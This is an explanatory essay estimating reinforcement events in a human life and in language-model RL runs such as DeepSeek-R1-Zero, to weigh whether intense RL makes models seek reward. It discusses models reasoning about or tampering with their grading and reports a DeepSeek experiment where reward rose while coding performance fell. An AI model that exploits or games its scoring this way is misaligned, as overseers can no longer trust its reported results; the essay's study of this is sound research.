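# Counting reinforcement events in a human lifetime and in a reinforcement-learning training run

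## What is the comparison between a human life and a training run meant to settle?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a procedure scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies use it after pretraining, the phase in which a language model learns to predict text, to make the model better at mathematics, programming and long tasks. Psychologists and neuroscientists use much of the same mathematics to describe how animals and people learn from food, pain, praise and failure.

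The comparison bears on a dispute in AI safety about whether a system trained on reward will end up seeking reward. Some researchers expect that it will, choosing actions because it expects them to score well, even when scoring well differs from completing the task. Such a system might tamper with its own grading. Others doubt this, and often point out that humans learn from reward all their lives but mostly don't make it their goal. One reply is that a human life is much milder training than a company gives a model, so human restraint is weak evidence about models. Counting the reinforcement events in each can partly test whether human training really is milder.

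### Learning from scored attempts

A reinforcement learner has a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the network's parameters, or weights, determine the policy. One complete attempt at a task is an *episode*, or rollout. The *reward* is the number the training procedure assigns to the attempt, at the end or along the way.

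Suppose a model has to add 487 and 658, and makes 16 separate attempts. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. Four of them arrive at 1,145 and twelve do not. A checking program gives a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, which makes the group average 4/16, or 0.25. The *advantage* of an attempt is its reward minus that average: +0.75 for a right answer, −0.25 for a wrong one. For each attempt the algorithm then works out which small change to the weights would have made that attempt more probable, multiplies the change by the advantage, and averages over the group:

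change in weights ∝ (1/16) × Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(attemptᵢ)

Here π(attemptᵢ) is the probability that the policy gave to attempt *i*, ∇ log π is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest, and Aᵢ is the advantage. A negative advantage reverses the direction. The formula produces a single *weight update*, which makes the four successful attempts slightly more likely to recur and the twelve failed ones slightly less likely. If all 16 attempts had been right, every advantage would have been zero and this formula would have left the weights unchanged. Real training runs pool many such problems into each update and repeat the cycle many times.

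Reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier. The formula doesn't require the model to receive reward as an input or to represent it. The update strengthens whatever computation produced the successful attempts, which might be carrying the one correctly, rechecking the answer, or guessing what the checking program accepts.

In the brain, the usual counterpart is the *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward a person receives or now expects and the reward they expected a moment before. On the standard account, dopamine neurons signal this difference, and the signal changes the strength of recently active connections between neurons. Like the advantage, the prediction error compares an outcome with an expectation, so an expected success produces little learning.

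### Turner's case against reward as the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued from this mechanism that trained systems will probably not make reward their main goal. In his account, reward "chisels" patterns of thought into the learner, and those patterns need not be aimed at reward. He was disputing the opposite belief, which he found among AI safety researchers and in the field's standard textbook. He defined a "reward optimizer" by its behaviour, as a system that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward.

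Turner's main illustration is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward, and the brain credits the thoughts that led there, such as the thought that the shop is nearby or that the evening will be fun. Those thoughts become more likely in similar situations. If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the brain would credit that thought, and the person would become a little more of a reward-seeker. Turner accepts that this can happen but denies that it happens by default, because reward does not by itself create thoughts about reward for the learning process to strengthen.

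Turner then considers an AI that is rewarded for putting trash in a bin, through a button that a human presses. Training strengthens its trash-related computations. Later the AI learns that the button delivers the reward. On Turner's account, it leaves the button alone because it has never been reinforced for seeking it. If the AI already aims at tidy rooms, it can also foresee that pressing the button would retrain it to press the button, which would lead to fewer tidy rooms. Turner thinks people usually decline to "wirehead", or stimulate their own reward circuitry directly, for the same reason. They have come to care about other things, such as dogs, and because of those values they don't want to become the person wireheading would make them.

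Mathematicians have proved that some algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward, which seems to contradict Turner. Value iteration, for instance, keeps a table of each state's value and repeatedly passes that value back to neighbouring states, so the learner would eventually cross the globe for an intensely rewarding drug. Turner answers that such proofs assume conditions no real agent meets. People do not sample every drug, and a machine that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

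A more intuitive objection is that training keeps whatever scores well, so it should produce systems that want to score well. Turner replies that evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, reproductive success, including that of relatives) but did not produce creatures that aim at it. He adds that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, training favours a system that seeks red objects as much as one that seeks reward.

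Humans matter to this argument because they are the one familiar case of a generally intelligent learner whose reward signal can be told apart from its aims. Turner thinks they are probably reinforcement learners in the relevant ways, but he concedes that the human evidence supports both sides. Some people value reward strongly and many value it weakly, and he guesses that most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure. He regards such facts as the best remaining evidence for the view he rejects.

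In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. These methods adjust a policy directly from scored attempts, as in the addition example, without using an explicit model of what actions lead to. People do use such a model, at least for decisions that matter to them, so the claim as limited does not clearly apply to its main living example. The essay also does not analyse reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model, which is now the usual case.

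### The dispute over whether humans are informative

In the discussion beneath the essay, one critic doubted that the human example bears on AI at all, because human brains do not look like pure reward learners. The critic argued that a parent's hope for a child's success and the fear of death fit badly with a theory in which every desire comes from reward received within one lifetime. Evolution selected whole minds, and it would be odd if the best design it could reach were reward learning alone.

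A commenter more sympathetic to Turner replied that a system can have other machinery and still be a reinforcement learner. The code for an artificial one may include a component that learns to predict observations, along with plenty of fixed code, and programmers still call the whole thing a reinforcement learner. The brain also has inborn circuits, such as those that regulate the heartbeat. The critic responded that, whatever the brain is called, its other machinery has a massive effect on which goals a person ends up with. The two were close to agreement by then, since the sympathetic commenter granted that lifetime reward is only one influence on human goals, though an outsized one, and preferred the softer claim that a trained agent won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward.

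The softer claim survives the objection, because a single species in which reward learning coexists with other aims is enough to show that the combination is possible. But one species is a poor guide to how often the combination will arise in machines that lack other human features. Several of those features might explain why it arises in humans. *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, for example, credits a component of the human reward function that it calls "Approval Reward".

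### The argument from intensity

The reply that calls for counting sets aside differences in kind and appeals to differences in amount. It has three steps:

1. Enough optimization for reward makes reward-seeking likely.
2. A human life supplies much less of that optimization than a training run does.
3. So the fact that most humans do not live for reward is weak evidence about AI.

Similarly, if volunteers in a drug trial take a hundredth of the normal dose and report no side effects, a doctor learns little about the side effects of the normal dose, however similar the volunteers are to the patients.

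Let H be the hypothesis that reinforcement learning at the strength of a modern training run usually produces reward-seekers. Human restraint counts against H to the extent that restraint is more probable if H is false, as measured by the ratio P(restraint | not H) / P(restraint | H). If a life applies only a small fraction of the optimization in a run, restraint is likely whether or not H is true. With made-up values of 0.95 and 0.90, the ratio is about 1.06, and someone who began at even odds on H would end at 49%. If a life applies as much optimization as a run does, then most people should be reward-seekers if H is true, and they are not. With made-up values of 0.95 and 0.20, the ratio is 4.75, and the same person would drop to about 17%.

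Counts can test premise 2, that a human life supplies much less reinforcement than a training run. If premise 2 is false, the argument from intensity fails. The critic's doubt about Turner's essay would remain, because it depends on what else is in a human brain and would apply even to a person who had received more reinforcement than any model. If premise 2 is true, the conclusion still needs premise 1, which no count of events or operations can establish.

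The critic in the discussion of Turner's essay supplied a plausible mechanism for premise 1. A system that understands its situation well and picks the actions it expects to score highest will tend to outscore one that only tries to do the task, and gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights in the addition example) favours what scores higher. This advantage exists wherever the scoring departs even slightly from the task, as human grading nearly always does, and more training gives a small advantage longer to build up.

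However long training lasts, it may not make a system seek reward. *Physics of RL*, a post of March 2026, points out that a learner could, in the limiting case, memorize a good action for every training situation and never represent reward. The post offers a toy mathematical model of when reward-seeking comes to dominate. It sorts episodes by whether the system reasons about its own grading, then tracks how common that reasoning is, how well the system performs with and without it, how quickly performance improves in each case, and how far improvement in one environment carries over to others. In a single environment, reasoning about the grader takes over if it starts with a large enough lead in performance or improves fast enough to gain one. Otherwise task-specific habits can prevail. Adding environments tends to favour reward-focused reasoning if it transfers between them at least as well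 as the habits do. In the model, a system that starts with less of this reasoning needs more varied training before the reasoning dominates, and the boundary is close to a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

The post acknowledges that its assumptions are unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task by ordinary means doesn't help the reward-focused route at all. It proposes experiments on language models but reports none, though it notes that reward-seeking reasoning has appeared in real training without anyone intending it. Other writers have reached the idea about variety informally. Turner himself conceded that a broad curriculum might reinforce reward-based thinking across many tasks, while each task-specific habit is reinforced only in its own setting. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, similarly suggests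 that training may favour a single goal that applies in every context because more circumstances reinforce it.

If variety matters this much, the word "enough" in premise 1 is too vague. A learner that repeats one sum a billion times could turn out very different from one that works through a billion different problems. Premise 2 is also vague, because optimization for reward has no agreed unit. Four quantities are natural candidates.

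| Quantity | What it counts | In the addition example |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement events | Occasions on which an outcome, or a prediction error about an outcome, changes how likely the preceding behaviour is to recur | 16 |
| Weight updates | Changes to a network's parameters or, in the brain, to the strength of synapses | 1 |
| Learning compute | Arithmetic operations spent while the system learns | All the arithmetic of producing 16 answers and calculating the update |
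| Reward information | How much the rewards could tell the learner, in bits | At most 16 bits, one for each right-or-wrong score |

Which learner has had more reinforcement can depend on which of these four measures is used. If the model writes out its working at ten times the length, compute rises steeply while the other three quantities stay the same. If the algorithm applies the same 16 advantages in two batches of eight instead of all at once, the number of updates doubles but the number of events does not change. A larger network does more arithmetic on the same 16 scores but gets no more information from the checking program about which answers were right. A human life could therefore exceed a training run on one measure and fall far short on another. In that case, premise 2 is neither true nor false until someone specifies the unit and gives a reason to think it governs what a learner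 comes to want.

No published work appears to compare a human life with a training run on all four quantities. The estimates have to come from separate sources, chiefly neuroscience and psychology for the human life and AI developers' technical reports for the training run. These sources were mostly written to answer different questions and do not use the same units.

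## How many reinforcement events does a human life contain?

An 80-year life with 16 waking hours a day contains about 29,000 days, or 470,000 waking hours, 28 million waking minutes or 1.7 billion waking seconds. The number of reinforcement events in that life can be estimated by multiplying one of these totals by a rate. One event per day gives about 29,000 over a lifetime, and 2.5 per second gives about 4.2 billion. The choice of rate can therefore change the answer more than 100,000-fold, while a shorter life or more sleep would change it by a modest fraction.

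The rate is hard to measure because a reinforcement event has two parts, an outcome and the change in behaviour that results from it. An observer can count how often a child hears praise or falls over, but can't see whether each occasion changed the child's behaviour. A physiologist can record a chemical signal that drives learning, mostly in laboratory animals, but often can't tell which outcome triggered it. No one appears to have counted both parts together in a person, so every lifetime figure is extrapolated from related data.

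### Approval and disapproval in childhood

The human event that most resembles a training reward is explicit feedback, when somebody approves or disapproves of what a child has just done. Hart and Risley's *The early catastrophe* (2003) gives hourly rates of such feedback for American families. They observed 42 families for an hour a month, from when the child was seven to nine months old until the child turned three, and tried to record everything that happened to and around the child. From 1,318 of these visits, they counted the parents' encouraging words and prohibitions.

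| Families | Encouragements an hour | Prohibitions an hour | Both, in a 5,200-hour year | Both, by age four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional (13 families) | 32 | 5 | 192,000 | 770,000 |
| Working-class (23) | 12 | 7 | 99,000 | 395,000 |
| On welfare (6) | 5 | 11 | 83,000 | 333,000 |

The 5,200-hour year assumes that a young child is awake for about 14 hours a day. Hart and Risley were interested in the balance between the two kinds of feedback, which ranged from six encouragements per prohibition in professional families to two prohibitions per encouragement in families on welfare. The balance matters less for a count of events, since both praise and reprimands can change behaviour. The combined totals for these two groups differ only by a factor of 2.3.

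Hart and Risley extrapolated each total from about 31 hours of observation per child to 20,800 hours of life. The welfare group contained only six families, all of them African American. The researchers recruited some families through friends and a preschool where they had worked, and otherwise favoured families that owned their home and had a telephone, because these seemed likely to stay in the study. The presence of a visitor with a tape recorder may also have made parents more talkative or more polite. Hart and Risley called their figures a first approximation, though they doubted the error could be as large as tenfold.

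Later researchers disputed the sample, chiefly in debates over the study's best-known claim, that children in welfare families hear some 30 million fewer words in their first years than the children of professionals. That claim depends on differences between the groups. The dispute affects an event count less, because even replacing the lowest total with the highest would only slightly more than double the count.

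The larger gap in the evidence is adulthood. A person who received feedback at the working-class toddler's rate of 19 an hour for all 470,000 waking hours would accumulate 8.9 million instances, but few adults hear approval or disapproval that often. If explicit feedback stopped at age four, the lifetime total would be about 400,000. The real number is probably in between, in the low millions. A count of words omits smiles, silences and unanswered messages, so including them would raise the total. Excluding the many remarks that have no effect, such as a repeated "no" that a toddler ignores, would lower it.

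### Steps and falls

Children also learn from the physical results of their actions, which nobody comments on. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement*, a wearable-sensor study, gives a figure of about 9,000 steps a day for toddlers learning to walk. That is about 3.3 million steps a year, more than 30 times the number of instances of explicit feedback a child in a working-class family receives.

Whether 9,000 steps are 9,000 reinforcement events depends on how well the child can predict their results. A step that lands exactly as expected teaches the child very little, while a fall teaches more. If one step in a hundred ended in a fall (a made-up rate), counting only falls would give 90 events a day instead of 9,000. The figure for a beginner must lie somewhere between, because a wobble or a near-miss is also informative. *Variety Wins*, a study of infant walking that draws on soccer-playing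 robots, points out that every step differs a little from all the others, in both the movement and the circumstances. The result of a step is therefore seldom completely certain, even for a competent toddler.

The number of surprises declines with practice. *How do novice and improver walkers move in their home environments?*, an analysis of home videos of infants, found that more experienced walkers fell less often. An adult who walked 9,000 steps a day for 80 years would take about 260 million steps, but would learn something about walking from hardly any of them. Counting repetitions would likewise overstate learning in chewing, typing and other skills that people repeat millions of times after they have stopped improving.

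### Meals and "35,000 decisions a day"

Popular articles often claim that an adult makes 35,000 decisions a day, which would come to about a billion in a lifetime. A frequently cited source, Hoomans's leadership article *35,000 Decisions* (2015), attributes the number to "various internet sources" and cites a 2013 book on decision-making by Sahakian and Labuzetta.

Joyful Public Speaking's blog post *Do we really make 35,000 ‘remotely conscious’ decisions per day?* (2022) traced the number after its author found it in a self-help book that gave no reference. The blogger traced it to a *Psychology Today* article, which linked to Hoomans, and calculated that 35,000 decisions a day means one every 2.5 seconds around the clock. During waking hours alone, it would mean one every 1.6 seconds. Fisher College of Business' *Staff Leadership Book Pick of the Month* repeats the number, citing Hoomans,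 the 2013 book and a study of food choices. Nobody in this chain describes how anyone counted the 35,000. Hoomans also repeats a claim from another internet source that people regret 143,262 decisions over a lifetime, which would be about five a day. That figure is closer to a count of bad outcomes, but it has no better support.

To make 35,000 seem more plausible, Hoomans compared it with 226.7 daily decisions about food alone. The food figure does come from a 2007 study, in which Brian Wansink and Jeffery Sobal asked 154 people how many decisions they made each day about eating and drinking. The average answer was 14.4. The same people then estimated how many decisions they made for a typical meal about when, what, how much and where to eat, and with whom. Wansink and Sobal multiplied these estimates by the number of meals, snacks and drinks in a typical day and got 226.7. They took the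 difference of 212.3 between the two figures as a measure of "mindless" decisions.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The myth of 200 daily food decisions* (2025) describes a criticism by the psychologists Maria Almudena Claassen, Ralph Hertwig and Jutta Mata. People tend to give a higher total when they estimate the parts of something separately than when they estimate the whole, which psychologists call the subadditivity effect. Someone who guesses that housework takes six hours a week might give answers that add up to ten when asked separately about cooking, cleaning, laundry and shopping. The critics conclude that the extra 212 decisions came from the study's method of questioning. They object to its design but do not allege misconduct. Journals have retracted 18 of Wansink's articles, though not this one. A lifetime contains 420,000 food decisions at 14.4 a day, or 6.6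 million at 226.7 a day.

Even a reliable count of decisions would measure the wrong thing, because reinforcement requires a decision to have a result. Someone who sits in the usual chair at breakfast has arguably made a decision, but nothing follows from it that would make the same choice more or less likely tomorrow. Meals are a safer unit because food reliably rewards a hungry person. Three meals a day come to about 88,000 in a lifetime. But a meal consists of many mouthfuls, and a disappointing first bite can change how a person eats the rest, so meals seem like a natural unit only because people name and schedule them.

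### Dopamine as a teaching signal

Brain recordings come closer to the moments when learning happens. Neurons in the midbrain release dopamine into the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. These neurons usually fire slowly, but a short burst of firing raises the dopamine concentration in the striatum, typically for less than a second. Physiologists call this rise a *transient*.

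The classic evidence that the bursts carry prediction errors comes from recordings in monkeys. An unexpected drop of juice makes a monkey's dopamine neurons fire a burst. If a light regularly comes on before the juice, the neurons gradually start firing the burst in response to the light and stop firing it in response to the juice. Neurons that signaled only reward would still respond to every drop. If the light then comes on and no juice follows, the neurons fire less than usual when the juice should have arrived.

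A formula from reinforcement learning reproduces this pattern. In its simplest form, which ignores any discount for delay, the prediction error δ is

δ = r + V(now) − V(before)

where r is the reward received, V(now) is the further reward that the animal now expects, and V(before) is what it expected a moment earlier. Let the juice be worth 1. The first, unexpected drop gives 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the light gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, because it brings no juice but raises the expectation of juice. The juice that follows gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Missing juice gives 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which corresponds to the dip in firing.

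Dopamine neurons also behave similarly, which suits a general teaching signal. According to *Encoding of Aversion by Dopamine and the Nucleus Accumbens*, most of them, in both primates and rodents, respond to rewards and reward-predicting cues with the same kind of brief burst. Schultz (2007), in *Multiple Dopamine Functions at Different Time Courses*, noted that there are far too few dopamine neurons to encode in detail all the kinds of behaviour that damage to the dopamine system disrupts. Both observations are consistent with dopamine signalling to much of the striatum whether things are going better or worse than expected, while other circuits control the details of movement.

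Recordings alone can't establish that the bursts change behaviour. Experimenters have tested this by making dopamine neurons sensitive to light and then switching them on or off with a laser. McCutcheon, Cone and colleagues (2014), in *Optical suppression of drug-evoked phasic dopamine release*, summarize the results. Mice come to prefer places where experimenters have activated their dopamine neurons, rats will work the laser themselves to activate them, and animals avoid places where experimenters have silenced them. McCutcheon and colleagues regard transients as both necessary and sufficient for positive reinforcement. A transient is therefore a reasonable candidate for a reinforcement event, with the reservation that dopamine in the striatum also varies with movement, so some transients may have nothing to do with reward. (How dopamine alters synapses is a separate question from how often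 it is released.)

### How often do transients occur?

The older counting method is fast-scan cyclic voltammetry, in which a carbon fibre in the brain detects dopamine electrically ten or more times a second. *Intravascular Food Reward* used this method in 12 anaesthetised rats and found 3.4 dopamine transients a minute in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in motivation. The study described this activity as similar to what other researchers had seen in awake animals. At 3.4 a minute, 28 million waking minutes would contain 95 million transients.

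Other results show that this rate is unstable. McCutcheon and colleagues used the same method in the same part of the accumbens, also in anaesthetised rats, and saw spontaneous transients in only one of the 13, at 1.7 a minute. After they injected cocaine and raclopride, which blocks certain dopamine receptors, 11 of the 13 rats produced about ten a minute.

Robinson, Heien and Wightman (2002), in *Frequency of Dopamine Concentration Transients Increases in Dorsal and Ventral Striatum*, recorded male rats alone and while meeting other rats, and found more dopamine transients during the meetings. A rate measured in a solitary, sedated animal therefore probably understates the rate in a social one.

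Newer methods detect more dopamine transients. Salinas, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct sub-second dopamine signaling in dorsolateral striatum*, explain that voltammetry in living animals has worked mainly in the rat accumbens, and that small signals and contamination have probably hindered it in the upper striatum of mice. They used a protein that glows more brightly when dopamine binds to it, and recorded spontaneous transients lasting about a second or less in the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in movement and habit. The transients appeared before the mice had received any drug.

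*Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* (Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues, 2023) reports the highest rates, which come from the same region. Mice explored a dark, empty arena for 30 minutes at a time, with no food, task or signals. A depth camera filmed them, and software divided their behaviour into short recurring units called syllables, such as a turn, a rear onto the hind legs or a pause in a particular posture. There were 37 common syllables, with a median length of 0.4 seconds. Dopamine rose briefly nearly every time a mouse performed one.

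These rises were almost as large, on average, as those in mice that had just found food. In separate sessions, six mice that had gone without food for a few hours came across pieces of chocolate chip. On the researchers' standardized scale, spontaneous transients in mice wandering around an empty arena averaged 2.12, and transients at the chocolate averaged 2.36, although the chocolate average came from only ten transients.

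When a mouse performed a syllable during an unusually large transient, it used that syllable more over the next several minutes. To find out whether dopamine was the cause, the researchers chose a target syllable and stimulated dopamine release 75% of the times software detected it. They used a quarter-second pulse of light, calibrated so that the release matched a natural transient. Mice performed the target more often and continued to do so the next day without stimulation. Other syllables did not become more frequent. A later review, *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, treats these results as strong evidence that dopamine shapes behaviour from moment to moment even without an obvious reward.

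The researchers detected 5,247 spontaneous transients in the chocolate experiment. If these came from one 30-minute session with each of the six mice, the rate was about 29 a minute, or one every two seconds. The median syllable lasted 0.4 seconds, so counting one transient per syllable instead gives up to 2.5 a second. This is an upper limit because a few long syllables would pull the average length above the median. Over a human lifetime, the two rates would give about 820 million and 4.2 billion transients.

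These transients may not all count as reinforcement events. Each had a small effect, and only some of the mice learned from the light pulses. When Markowitz and colleagues used recent dopamine to predict how often mice would perform each syllable, the predictions correlated with actual behaviour at 0.20, compared with 0.04 when they shifted the dopamine record in time. Their model also assumed that a transient's influence on syllable use fades over roughly 100 syllables, or about a minute, in line with their measurements. A brief effect still meets the definition of a reinforcement event, but several billion effects that mostly fade within minutes would produce less lasting change than the total suggests.

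It is also unclear what the dopamine was responding to. Markowitz and colleagues suggest that the motor system may use dopamine to favour some movements over others, or that dopamine may mark a movement that was unusual in its context or a mismatch between expected and actual sensations. They also consider whether the brain treats random fluctuations as rewards, but think this unlikely. Their simulation of a reinforcement learner matched the mice's behaviour best when it treated dopamine as the reward itself, though they caution that some versions based on prediction errors fit too. On most of these accounts, a mouse comes to turn left more often without anything good having happened to it. This is reinforcement in the technical sense, but people who say that humans learn from reward have in mind things like praise and pizza.

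### Lifetime totals

| What counts as an event | Rate | Total in 80 years | What the total assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memorable success or failure | 1 a day | 29,000 | People learn only from outcomes that stand out |
| A meal | 3 a day | 88,000 | Each meal is a single outcome |
| A food decision, from one overall estimate | 14.4 a day | 420,000 | Every decision has a result that affects later choices |
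| A food decision, from separate estimates added up | 226.7 a day | 6.6 million | As above, and the questions did not inflate the answers |
| Spoken approval or disapproval | 19 an hour | 8.9 million | Adults receive as much as toddlers in the working-class families of Hart and Risley |
| A dopamine transient in the rat accumbens | 3.4 a minute | 95 million | People at their daily business resemble anaesthetised rats |
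| A step | 9,000 a day | 260 million | Adults learn from every step, as beginners might |
| A detected transient in the mouse dorsolateral striatum | 29 a minute | 820 million | Short recordings of six mice represent a human life |
| A "decision" in the popular sense | 35,000 a day | 1 billion | An unsourced number happens to be right |
| A behavioural syllable with its transient | 2.5 a second | 4.2 billion | People act in units as short as those of mice, and dopamine reinforces each one |

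The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some events more than once. A child's day at school might contain one exam result, a hundred remarks from teachers and friends, and tens of thousands of dopamine transients, some of them triggered by the exam result and the remarks.

The lifetime total depends on what counts as a reinforcement event, so there is no single true value. For outcomes that another person judges, a few million is a reasonable figure. Even the professional families' rate of 37 an hour, kept up for 80 years, would give only 17 million. For internal teaching signals, the rodent studies suggest between 100 million and 4 billion. Better measurements would not close the gap between these two ranges.

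The rodent figures may not apply to humans, whose bodies are larger and slower than those of mice. If human action came in units of two seconds instead of 0.4, the top total would fall from 4.2 billion to about 840 million. The count also depends on the brain region. Markowitz and colleagues found a transient with nearly every syllable in one region, but in the neighboring dorsomedial striatum, transients were less frequent and did not predict which syllables the mice would use. They warned that their finding probably doesn't hold for the ventral striatum either, which includes the accumbens. One could argue for leaving such regions out of the count, or for counting each region's signals separately, which would raise the total.

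In the mouse data, dopamine rose nearly every time the animals turned or reared, even though these movements are very familiar to an adult mouse. Well-predicted outcomes produce little prediction error, so familiarity might still affect how much is learned. If human dopamine behaves the same way, the number of transients may fall little with age, while people learn less from each one.

### Replay during rest and sleep

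All these totals cover waking life only. When a rat rests or sleeps after running through a maze, neurons in its hippocampus, a region important for memory, often fire again in the same order as during the run, but within a fraction of a second. Many neuroscientists think this *replay* helps the brain learn from experiences after they end. People can do something similar on purpose, as when someone lies awake going over an awkward remark and resolves not to repeat it.

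How much replay could add depends on its speed and how much of the night it fills, neither of which is well established for humans. Suppose it runs at ten times the speed of the original experience. If it fills a tenth of an eight-hour night, it covers eight hours of experience, or half a waking day, and raises a count by 50%. If it fills the whole night, it covers 80 hours, or five waking days, and multiplies the highest total in the table by six, to about 25 billion. These inputs are made up, and the calculation also assumes that the brain replays everything equally and learns as much from a repeat as from the original.

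However, replay brings no new outcome. The rat doesn't find the food a second time, and nobody hears the awkward remark again. Some artificial learners similarly store past attempts and compute several weight updates from each one. We would naturally count each of these as one attempt and several updates. Counted the same way, replay multiplies the brain's updates but doesn't change the number of outcomes a person has lived through.

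## How many reinforcement events does a training run contain?

Reinforcement events should be easier to count in a training run than in a human life, because software sets up every attempt and records every score. The total is the number of steps multiplied by the number of attempts per step. But developers often publish only one of these numbers, or don't make clear what they mean by a step.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, counts one cycle of answering, scoring and updating as a step. But some developers have the model write a large batch of answers and make several weight updates from it before writing more. A "step" could then mean either a single update or the whole round, and the resulting step counts can differ by a factor of ten or more.

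### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek published unusually full figures for one large run. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers describe how they trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They started from a pretrained model and went straight to reinforcement learning, without first showing it worked solutions. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers to each, and training lasted 10,400 steps:

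32 × 16 = 512 answers per step

512 × 10,400 = 5,324,800 answers

32 × 10,400 = 332,800 presentations of a question

The run therefore contained about 5.3 million episodes. Each answer could earn two equally weighted rewards, one for being correct and one for following the required format.

The model wrote 8,192 answers at a time, and the researchers split these at random into 16 batches of 512, which matches the stated batch size. A figure caption defines a training step as a single policy update, so each step used one of these batches. The 10,400 steps therefore correspond to 650 rounds of writing and a total of 5.3 million answers. If a step meant a whole round, the total would be 85 million.

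The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, supports the count. Its graphs of the run extend to about 10,000 steps, and it gives the same batch settings for a smaller sister model. The number of distinct questions is less certain. The researchers say that training went through the questions 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 questions, but the supplement lists only 80,000 reasoning questions: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. The model made an average of 26 or 67 attempts at each question, depending on which figure is right. The discrepancy affects how varied the training was but not the number of episodes.

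The training ran on 512 graphics processors for about 198 hours, or just over eight days, and the model produced 7.5 scored answers a second. A person who heard approval or disapproval 19 times an hour, the rate for toddlers in Hart and Risley's working-class families, would need 48 years to hear as many judgments. The run's total is therefore similar to the few million judged outcomes in a human life.

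R1-Zero was a research model. The researchers added further training stages for DeepSeek-R1, which they intended for users. The last stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, or about 870,000 episodes if the batch size stayed the same. Only the final 400 steps used scores from a model that predicts human preferences, because the researchers found that more of this training could lead to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring. In one experiment, graphed in the *Nature* supplement, reward kept rising over several hundred steps while performance on programming problems fell. This shows that a model can learn to exploit a flaw in the reward within far fewer episodes than R1-Zero's total. It doesn't show that the model was seeking reward, since updates can strengthen a high-scoring habit in a model that never represents reward.

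### Groups in which every answer scores the same

Not every one of the 5.3 million answers was a reinforcement event. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), calculates the advantage of answer *i* as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

This is the advantage from the addition example divided by the standard deviation. When 4 of 16 answers were right, the standard deviation was 0.43, so each right answer now has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If 15 of the 16 answers are right, the wrong answer has an advantage of −3.87 and each right one only +0.26. An unusual result therefore has a larger effect, much as an unexpected drop of juice does in a monkey.

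If all 16 answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero, as in the addition example. (Programmers usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, which would otherwise be zero.) *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) calls the questions behind such groups "zero-variance" prompts and notes that they contribute nothing to the policy gradient. R1-Zero's algorithm also applied a small penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model, so a uniform group could still affect the weights slightly, but this effect is unrelated to reward. An answer in a uniform group is therefore an episode but not a reinforcement event.

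How often this happens depends on difficulty. If the model has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly, and its attempts are independent, the probability that all 16 get the same mark is

p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶

| Chance of a right answer | Chance that all 16 answers get the same mark |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% |
| 80% or 20% | 2.8% |
| 90% or 10% | 19% |
| 95% or 5% | 44% |
| 99% or 1% | 85% |

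Average accuracy alone doesn't determine the number of uniform groups. A model that gets half its answers right might have an even chance on every question, so that almost every group provides a training signal. It might instead always solve half the questions and never solve the rest, so that no group provides one.

A small experiment shows how large the loss can be. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with eight answers per question. At the first step, 7.1% of the answers were right. If every question had been equally hard, all eight answers would have been wrong in 55% of the groups. Because questions vary in difficulty, the true share was probably higher. By the end, accuracy had levelled off at between 50% and 54%, which is compatible with almost any share of lost groups.

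There appears to be no published figure for the share of R1-Zero's groups that were uniform. The effective total would be about 2.7 million if half were uniform and about 530,000 if nine-tenths were. The format reward would have kept some groups from being uniform, since 16 wrong answers can still differ in whether they follow the format.

Uniform groups take as much compute to generate as useful ones, so developers have good reason to avoid them. Khatri and colleagues got better final results when they dropped such groups from each batch, and also when they permanently removed any question that the model had answered correctly at least 90% of the time. Another method draws replacement questions until the batch is full. The number of answers used in training can therefore be smaller than the number the model wrote, and a published batch size may refer to either.

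### Other documented runs

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 technical report, describes training on a larger scale. The model first made 16 attempts at each question. If between 1 and 12 were right, it made 128 more, and the group entered training only if between 13 and 102 of those were right. This removes nearly all the groups that would have taught the model nothing.

Each batch held 7,040 sequences after "packing", which joins short answers end to end to fill the available space. A packed sequence can contain several answers, but Microsoft AI capped the total at 12,000 answers per batch. Every 1,000 steps therefore adds between 7 million and 12 million episodes, and the run would have passed R1-Zero's total within about 760 steps. The report gives the length of training only as "many thousands of steps". At a hypothetical 5,000 steps, the total would be between 35 million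 and 60 million episodes.

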